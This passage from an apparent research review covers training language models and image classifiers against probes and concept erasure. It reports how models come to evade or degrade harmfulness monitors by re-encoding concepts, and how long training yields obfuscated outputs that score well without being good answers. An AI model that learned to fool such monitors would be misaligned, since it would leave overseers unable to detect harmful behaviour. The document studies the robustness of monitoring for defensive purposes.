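On Llama, the frozen copy also lowered harmfulness to 0.01, compared with 0.19 for the refit probe. The original probe kept an AUROC of 0.85 with the frozen copy, compared with 0.52 with the refit probe.

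Training with the frozen copy made the models less harmful and preserved the monitor better, but the models also refused more safe requests. On a second set of safe prompts, not used to choose checkpoints, the Mistral model trained with the frozen copy answered 67%, while the one trained against the refit probe answered 91%. The 80% threshold evidently determined how far the reward could push the models.

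The comparison has other weaknesses. Fel and colleagues ran each setting once, and they tried many more settings for the reward than for the probe penalty before choosing the best. The extra settings probably don't explain the difference, because on Mistral the frozen copy produced an acceptable checkpoint at every strength from 0.25 to 4, with harmfulness never above 0.09. The probe penalty didn't reduce harmfulness below 0.15 at any strength without damaging the model too much or making it refuse too often.

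Fel and colleagues' rerun of the probe method also did worse than the original experiment. Their Mistral model scored 0.21 on the 40 held-out prompts, compared with the 0.06 reported by Libon and colleagues. The protocols differed in several ways, including the rule for choosing checkpoints. The choice of prompts for the updates may be particularly important, since the original experiment used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while Fel and colleagues describe using 32 harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

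That could also explain why the two experiments disagree about how the frozen probe fails. In the original experiment, harmful and harmless activations shifted together, which leaves the old probe's AUROC unchanged. In the rerun, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates when the gradient passed through the probe, whether or not the researchers refitted it. A uniform shift can't cause that drop. If only harmful answers are penalized, the easiest change may be to move only their activations, which narrows the gap along the old direction. Neither experiment varied the mix of prompts to check this.

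### Why a frozen reader can succeed in one setup and fail in the other

A frozen probe left Mistral and Llama harmful in one experiment, and a frozen reader made them almost harmless in the other. The results are compatible because different things were frozen. For a text *x*, the two scores are

frozen probe on the changing model: z = w · h_now(x) + b

frozen probe on a frozen copy: z = w · h_start(x) + b

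In both formulas, *w* and *b* stay constant. In the first, the activation h_now(x) depends on the weights being trained, so the model can lower the score of a bomb recipe without changing a word of it. In the second, the score depends only on the text, so the model has to write something else to lower it. The probe also doesn't need refitting, because the copy's activations for a given text don't change.

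The matched runs by Fel and colleagues separate this effect from that of the gradient. All lasted 50 updates.

| Reader | Route into training | Harmfulness | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on the changing model | Gradient | Stalls at 0.53–0.62 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Refit probe on the changing model | Gradient | 0.05–0.07 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Probe on the changing model | Reward | Falls quickly | 0.84–0.86 |
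| Difference of means on a frozen copy | Reward | Below 0.05 within 10–20 updates | About 0.84 |

Refitting the probe restored the intended behaviour when the gradient passed through it, but the original probe still failed. When their harmfulness was 0.05 to 0.07, these models answered only 36% to 52% of safe requests. A probe on the changing model also worked when its score was used as a reward, so freezing the whole reader isn't strictly necessary over a run of this length.

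In a control that tests the gradient more directly, Fel and colleagues added the original experiment's penalty to training with the frozen copy. The penalty's gradient passed through a frozen probe on the changing model. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15, to 0.67, on Mistral and by 0.10, to 0.74, on Llama. The rest of the training was the same, so the extra gradient probably caused the drop.

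The change in the concept's direction doesn't by itself explain the loss. The difference between the harmful and safe averages rotated by up to 62 degrees on Mistral with the gradient, but it also rotated by about 50 degrees with the frozen copy, where the original probe still worked. After the 90-degree rotation in the experiments of Libon and colleagues, the old probe could therefore be anywhere from fully working to useless, and the only way to find out is to apply it to the new activations.

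The choice of direction also mattered. When Fel and colleagues used other detectors on the frozen copy, including the linear probe and the sixteen-part detector from the original experiment, harmfulness after a prefilled opening was between 0.31 and 0.44. With the difference of means, it was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama. Part of the frozen copy's advantage over the refit probes therefore comes from a better training signal rather than from freezing.

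### What happens in longer runs

Fel and colleagues continued training with the frozen copy for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.85. But answers to harmful requests became moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. This is a harmless form of the obfuscated policy from the earlier reward experiments, where the text scores well without being a good answer.

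Long training with the gradient through a refit probe also damaged the model's text and made the original probe even less accurate. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Original probes at other layers, from about layer 6 upwards, had also lost accuracy because the gradient passes through all the layers below the refit probe, so switching to an original probe at a neighbouring layer would not have helped.

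The activations also grew longer. To keep training stable, the protocol excluded tokens from the penalty if their activations were more than twice the usual length. Some tokens eventually crossed this limit, so a low penalty late in such a run can mean that the activations have grown too long to be penalized.

Fresh linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers of this model. Nonlinear probes added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty. The concept was still linearly readable after 400 refits, which supports some researchers' prediction that the model would keep re-encoding it. However, this result comes from a single run on one small model. Fel and colleagues trained even smaller networks for thousands of steps and found that frequent refitting did push a concept into a nonlinear encoding.

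## 2026: how a concept moves, disappears or becomes nonlinear under a refit probe

The chat models could lower the harmfulness penalty by giving harmless answers, so they had little need to change how they encoded harmfulness. Fel and colleagues also studied networks in which the unwanted concept helps with the training task. Their image classifiers re-encoded the concept, removed it or encoded it nonlinearly, and the team used small artificial networks to work out why.

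### Birds and their backgrounds

The images come from a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines photographs of birds with separate landscapes. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a landbird or a waterbird. In all 2,066 training images, landbirds appear on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier can label every one correctly from the background alone.

The test images show 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would get every waterbird on land wrong and score 0%. The researchers trained DINOv2, a vision network that summarises an image in 384 numbers, and a small readout that turns these numbers into a decision. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

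To find the background's direction, they took 64 birds that each appear on both backgrounds and averaged the differences between the activations:

δ = average of (h_water − h_land), v = δ / |δ|

Both images in a pair show the same bird, so the bird's contribution largely cancels in the difference of means. The researchers use this difference as the probe and refit it on the same 128 images every 100 steps.

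The penalty applies to the decision's dependence on the background, while the harmfulness penalty applied to the presence of a concept in the activations. Let *s* be the readout's score for "waterbird". The slope g = ∇s · v measures how fast this score changes when the activation moves along *v*, and a = h · v is the activation's coordinate in that direction. Two of the seven penalties that Fel and colleagues compared are

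Gradient: g²

Gradient × Input: (g · a)²

Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty, when the whole network was trainable and the penalty was applied at the last layer. It also rose above 94% with all seven penalties when the researchers froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout. In the frozen model, the original direction detected the background as well as before, because the activations couldn't change. The changes described below therefore require a trainable encoder, here meaning the part of the network up to the penalised layer.

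### Re-encoding under a fixed direction

Without a penalty, the background's direction barely moved during training. With a penalty along the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background's direction moved away from the penalised one. The readout had become insensitive to the original direction, while the encoder supplied the same information along a new, unpenalised direction.

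Recomputing the direction moves the penalty to the new encoding. Fel and colleagues recomputed it every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps with the Gradient × Input penalty, using ten runs per interval. With the 50-step interval, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first recomputation and stayed there. This compares the same runs before and after recomputation, so some of the ten-point gain may come from the additional training.

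With longer intervals, the readout's dependence on the background fell sharply at each recomputation and could then increase again. Accuracy also dropped further after each recomputation before recovering. The interval therefore has to be short compared with the time the network takes to build a new encoding.

### How fast the concept grows back

Fel and colleagues estimate this time with a two-layer linear model. For simplicity, let it have one permitted feature *c* and one unwanted feature *u*, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is

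y = β_c c + β_u u

The encoder turns the input into an activation h = c W_c + u W_u, where W_c and W_u are vectors that it learns. A projection *P* then deletes the direction in which *u* was encoded when training against the concept began. This corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty. A linear head with weights *w* makes the prediction:

ŷ = w · P h

The loss is half the mean squared error. Before the projection, the model is fully trained and its loss is zero. The regrowth then follows in four steps:

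1. The projection deletes *u* but leaves *c* intact, so the prediction becomes β_c c and the error is ŷ − y = −β_u u.
2. The loss jumps from zero to β_u²/2. This is the task loss that the projection withholds, meaning the amount by which the model could lower its loss if it could use *u* again.
3. The derivative of the loss with respect to W_u is the average of the error times *u*, multiplied by Pw. It equals −β_u Pw, so a gradient step with learning rate η adds η β_u Pw to W_u.
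4. The coefficient of *u* in the prediction, which the projection had set to zero, is now η β_u |Pw|².

Writing *G* for the withheld loss β_u²/2, the new coefficient after one step is

η |Pw|² √(2G)

when β_u is positive. The regrowth is therefore proportional to the learning rate and to the square root of the withheld loss. It doesn't start slowly, because neither factor depends on how much of the new encoding already exists. |Pw| can't be zero either, since the head reads the permitted feature through the same weights. If *u* had been useless for the task, β_u and *G* would be zero and nothing would grow back.

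As the coefficient recovers, the withheld loss shrinks and the regrowth slows. If the head stays fixed and |Pw|² is 1, each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. The table shows how much of the original coefficient returns before the next recomputation. These values illustrate the formula and are not measurements on Waterbirds.

| Learning rate | After 50 steps | After 500 steps | After 5,000 steps |
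|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Each recomputation deletes the new encoding and raises the withheld loss again, which restarts the process. On Waterbirds the loss can also recover if the readout learns to identify the bird, which is enough to predict the label. Once the readout does this well, little error remains, so there is little pressure to use the background.

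A correlation between the two features lets the model recover the withheld loss with less reliance on *u*. Fel and colleagues calculate the effect for a correlation of 0.95, assuming the model learns both coefficients equally fast. When the permitted feature compensates most, the model has recovered 98% of the withheld loss but only 53% of its reliance on *u*. Without the correlation, it would have to recover 86% of that reliance to regain as much of the loss. With further training, however, the full reliance on *u* returns, so a short run can make the method look better than a long one would.

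### Where the new encoding appears

The update to W_u always points along Pw, the direction through which the head already reads the permitted feature *c*, so the two features, which had separate directions before the projection, now share one. Deleting the new direction of *u* also deletes part of *c*, which may contribute to the drops in accuracy on Waterbirds after each recomputation.

Fel and colleagues measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between the background and bird directions. When they refit a LEACE edit at every training step, the similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. In a language model penalised for relying on sycophancy, the comparable similarity stayed below 0.1, so the overlap isn't inevitable.

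The derivation also applies to deeper networks with a residual stream. Every layer below the projection receives a signal to rebuild the concept, so the new encoding doesn't have to originate in the layer directly below the projection.

In the linear model, a fresh linear probe can always find the new encoding. Two results are consistent with this. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a fresh linear probe remained perfect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the harmfulness probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, but the concept stayed linearly readable.

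### Penalties that make the class centres merge

The penalties had different effects on the last layer, even when the researchers kept recomputing the direction. They tracked the average activation of four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Under the Gradient penalty, these averages moved but stayed apart, whereas under Gradient × Input, the land and water averages for each kind of bird merged.

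The formulas explain the difference. Suppose the slope *g* is 3, and the background coordinate *a* is 1 for images with water and −1 for images with land. Gradient × Input then gives every image a penalty of 9. The derivatives are

with respect to the slope: 2 g a² = 6

with respect to the coordinate: 2 g² a = 18 for water and −18 for land

Gradient descent can lower this penalty by reducing the slope, so that the readout stops using the background. But here it changes the coordinates more than the slope, moving them towards zero from opposite sides. If both reach zero, the two centres coincide along *v* and the penalty disappears, even though the slope is still 3.

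The Gradient penalty is also 9 in this example, but it doesn't contain *a*, so moving the two classes together doesn't directly lower it. If the readout consists of ReLU units, its slope doesn't change when the activation moves slightly, so the penalty sends no gradient to the encoder. The readout on Waterbirds used GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the encoder could receive some gradient.

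The Integrated Gradients and Deletion penalties also contain the coordinate. Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the average slope between zero and its current value, and Deletion measures how much the score changes when the coordinate is set to zero. The Shuffle penalty replaces the coordinate with that of another image, which has no effect if all images have the same coordinate. The model can't lower the penalties that only measure the slope or add random noise just by making the coordinate zero or the same for all images. In last-layer experiments, the original direction's AUROC stayed near 1.0 with Gradient, SmoothGrad and Noise, but fell close to chance with the most accurate penalties.

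Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the gradient through *a* by a factor between 0 and 1, without changing the value of the penalty. At 0, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical factor, the original probe's AUROC fell abruptly, and this threshold was lower for stronger penalties. The gradient through *a* therefore causes the drop in the original probe's AUROC. But the test used only the original probe, so it doesn't show whether the model removed the background information or re-encoded it.

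In the main comparison at the last layer, both the original direction and a fresh nonlinear probe failed to detect the concept under the most accurate penalties, which Fel and colleagues interpret as erasure. Equal class means alone would not show erasure, because they rule out only linear probes.

In another set of Gradient × Input runs on DINOv2, though, the AUROC of fresh linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. The nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.02, so the lost information had not moved into an encoding that this probe could read. But 0.84 is far above chance, so the model still held much of the background information. On ResNet-50, the same penalty left the background linearly readable throughout training. The penalty can therefore destroy information about a concept, but these experiments don't show that it reliably removes all of it.

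The results also depended on the layer where the penalties were applied. At layer 9 of DINOv2, every penalty kept the original direction's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 85.9% with Gradient × Input to 93.8% with Shuffle.

### LEACE during training

Belrose and colleagues had left open whether gradient descent would circumvent a linear erasure kept in place during training. Fel and colleagues tested this by applying LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 while all the weights kept training. On the edited activations, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a fresh linear probe had 0.59. A nonlinear probe still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within the next two layers.

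LEACE made the average activations for land and water equal, but their covariances still had different orientations, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. The layers above could decode this difference. LEACE also gave lower worst-group accuracy at this layer than the penalties did.

The experiment shows that the background survives the edit, but it doesn't show that training moved it into the covariances. LEACE doesn't equalise covariances, so a nonlinear probe might have worked just as well immediately after the edit. Finding out what training adds requires comparing the representation before and after training under repeated erasure.

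### Refitting an erasure in a small network

Fel and colleagues made this comparison in an artificial network with seven random inputs, six permitted and one unwanted. The correct answer is yes or no, and its probability depends on all seven inputs. After 10,000 steps of ordinary training, the researchers inserted a projection between the network's two ReLU blocks to delete the linear encoding of the unwanted input. They then trained it for 6,000 more steps, refitting the projection at regular intervals.

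The table shows one run for each interval. R² is the share of the unwanted input's variation that a probe can predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last column gives the network's accuracy just after a new refit of the projection. The best possible accuracy on this task is 0.806 with the unwanted input and 0.652 without it.

| Interval between refits | Linear probe, R² | Accuracy after a new erasure |
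|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | About 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

With the longer intervals between refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding before the next refit. A new erasure then removed this encoding along with some of the permitted information, so accuracy fell below 0.652, the level achievable from the permitted inputs alone.

With the shorter intervals, the linear probe found almost no trace of the unwanted input, and a new erasure didn't hurt the network's performance. But the network couldn't have reached its accuracy of 0.80 without that input, so it was still using it. A nonlinear probe predicted the input with an R² of 0.99.

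The boundary between 10 and 20 steps does not hold in every run. In five other runs with an interval of 20 steps, the network first rebuilt the linear encoding, as in the table, but then switched to a nonlinear one. After 600 to 800 steps, its accuracy following a new erasure came within 0.01 of the best possible. By the end, a linear probe's R² just before a refit was 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for a nonlinear probe. The same interval can lead to either encoding, and a short run may end before the switch.

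A separate toy experiment supports the same conclusion. The network kept using a variable that its task required, even though a regularly retrained linear probe predicted that variable little better than chance.

### How ReLU units produce a nonlinear encoding

Even a single ReLU unit can encode an unwanted feature in a way that linear erasure can't fully delete. Suppose the unit receives *a* + *u*, where *a* comes from the permitted features and is 2 or −2, and *u* is the unwanted feature and is 1 or −1.

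| Permitted part *a* | Output if u = 1 | Output if u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |

The unit passes *u* on in full when *a* is 2 and blocks it when *a* is −2. On average, the output therefore contains *u*/2, the part a linear probe can detect. Subtracting that part leaves *u*/2 when *a* is 2 and −*u*/2 when *a* is −2. The average is now the same for both values of *u*, but a later layer that also has access to *a* can recover *u* by correcting the sign.

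Fel and colleagues found a smoother version of this pattern in the five runs. They multiplied the unwanted input by a combination of the permitted inputs, then divided the product by the length of the whole input vector. The resulting quantity accounted for 92% to 94% of the variation in the nonlinear encoding.

This encoding existed before training. Even in untrained networks, a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after the linear encoding had been deleted. Training with refits strengthened the nonlinear encoding from 8–9% to 27–29% of the activations' typical size, and the block above learned to use it. The LEACE result on DINOv2 may likewise reflect an encoding that existed before the edit.

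The nonlinear encoding develops more slowly than the linear one. At first, no later layer decodes it, so strengthening it hardly lowers the loss, and learning to decode it hardly helps while it is weak. The linear encoding grows at full speed from the first step, but every refit deletes it. Refits don't delete the nonlinear encoding, so it can keep growing, which is why frequent refitting favours it.

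A network without a nonlinear decoder can't benefit from this. When the researchers removed the block above the projection and left only a linear head, accuracy fell to chance within about 600 steps, even though a nonlinear probe could still read the unwanted input. The repeated projections had also destroyed the permitted information that the head needed.

A concept doesn't necessarily become nonlinear just because the layers above the probe could decode a nonlinear encoding. Language models have many nonlinear layers above the probe, but in the harmfulness experiment, nonlinear probes added almost nothing after 400 refits.

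### How to judge a claim of removal

As with the tweets, testing whether a concept has been removed requires fixed weights and held-out data. The test examples also need to separate the concept from whatever normally accompanies it. On the Waterbirds training images, a probe that recognised only birds would appear to detect the background perfectly. Testing on images of the same birds on both backgrounds avoids this problem.

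Probe results also depend on whether the activations are taken before or after the edit. When Fel and colleagues refit LEACE at the last layer during training, fresh probes on the activations before the edit had an AUROC above 0.96. After the edit, linear probes are at chance by construction. The rest of the network receives the edited activations, so a claim about what it can still use has to rest on them.

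The tests then go up the ladder of readers and end with the model's output.

| Test | If it detects the concept | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | The old encoding still works | The old direction or boundary fails, but the concept may be readable in another way |
| Fresh linear probe at the same layer | Re-encoding, if the original probe failed | There is no linear signal that this probe could learn from the available data |
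| Fresh nonlinear probes at the same layer | Nonlinear encoding, if linear probes failed | This is evidence of removal, limited to these kinds of probe and this amount of data |
| Fresh probes at later layers | The concept got past the tested layer | The concept may be gone, or still encoded in a form these probes can't read |
| Changing only the concept in the input | The output depends on the concept | The output ignores it on these inputs, but the layer may still carry it |

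A probe's failure means little unless the same kind of probe, fitted on the same number of examples, succeeds on the original model. In the runs where fresh probes fell to 0.84, they had scored 0.98 before training, so they could read the original encoding, but they may still be too weak to read a new one. Using several kinds of nonlinear probe reduces this risk. Comparing the model with one trained for equally long without the penalty separates the penalty's effect from that of ordinary training.

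A probe on a later layer can detect a concept that every probe missed at the tested layer. By the data processing inequality, this proves that the concept was present at the tested layer, as with LEACE at layer 9, provided that everything the later layers receive passes through the tested one. In a transformer, the tested layer must therefore be taken as the activations of all tokens together. Probing earlier layers can't settle the question, because if an image has water in the background, the first layers will normally encode it whether or not a later layer has lost it.

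A model can behave well while the concept stays readable, as the bird classifier did under the Gradient penalty, so testing the output does not show whether the concept can still be read.

If the output does change with the background, some information about the change must pass through the layer, but the layer alone might not be enough to infer the background. For example, let *a* and *z* be independent random signs, with *z* representing the background, and suppose the layer holds only their product. Flipping *z* changes the activation and may change the output, but *z* can't be inferred from the product without knowing *a*. The model would then depend on the concept even though the layer alone carries no information about it.

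A more specific test of the output is to use a new linear erasure to delete whatever linear encoding the layer currently has, then compare the model's accuracy with the limit, which is the best accuracy possible without the concept. If the model exceeds the limit, as the small network did (0.80 against 0.652), it must be using an encoding that the erasure missed. If it falls below the limit, the erasure probably damaged other information too. A result at or below the limit doesn't prove removal, because the model may carry a nonlinear encoding that it can't use. The test also requires knowing the limit, which is easy to calculate for artificial data but not for most language tasks.

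A model can also suppress a concept in its output in a way that is easy to undo. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) took small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to suppress one feature. Across 30 networks, a tree-based probe detected this feature with an average AUROC of 0.904 before suppression and still 0.777 after training that could also change the encoder. When the encoder was frozen during training, putting back the feature's original output weights and bias restored its reconstruction exactly.
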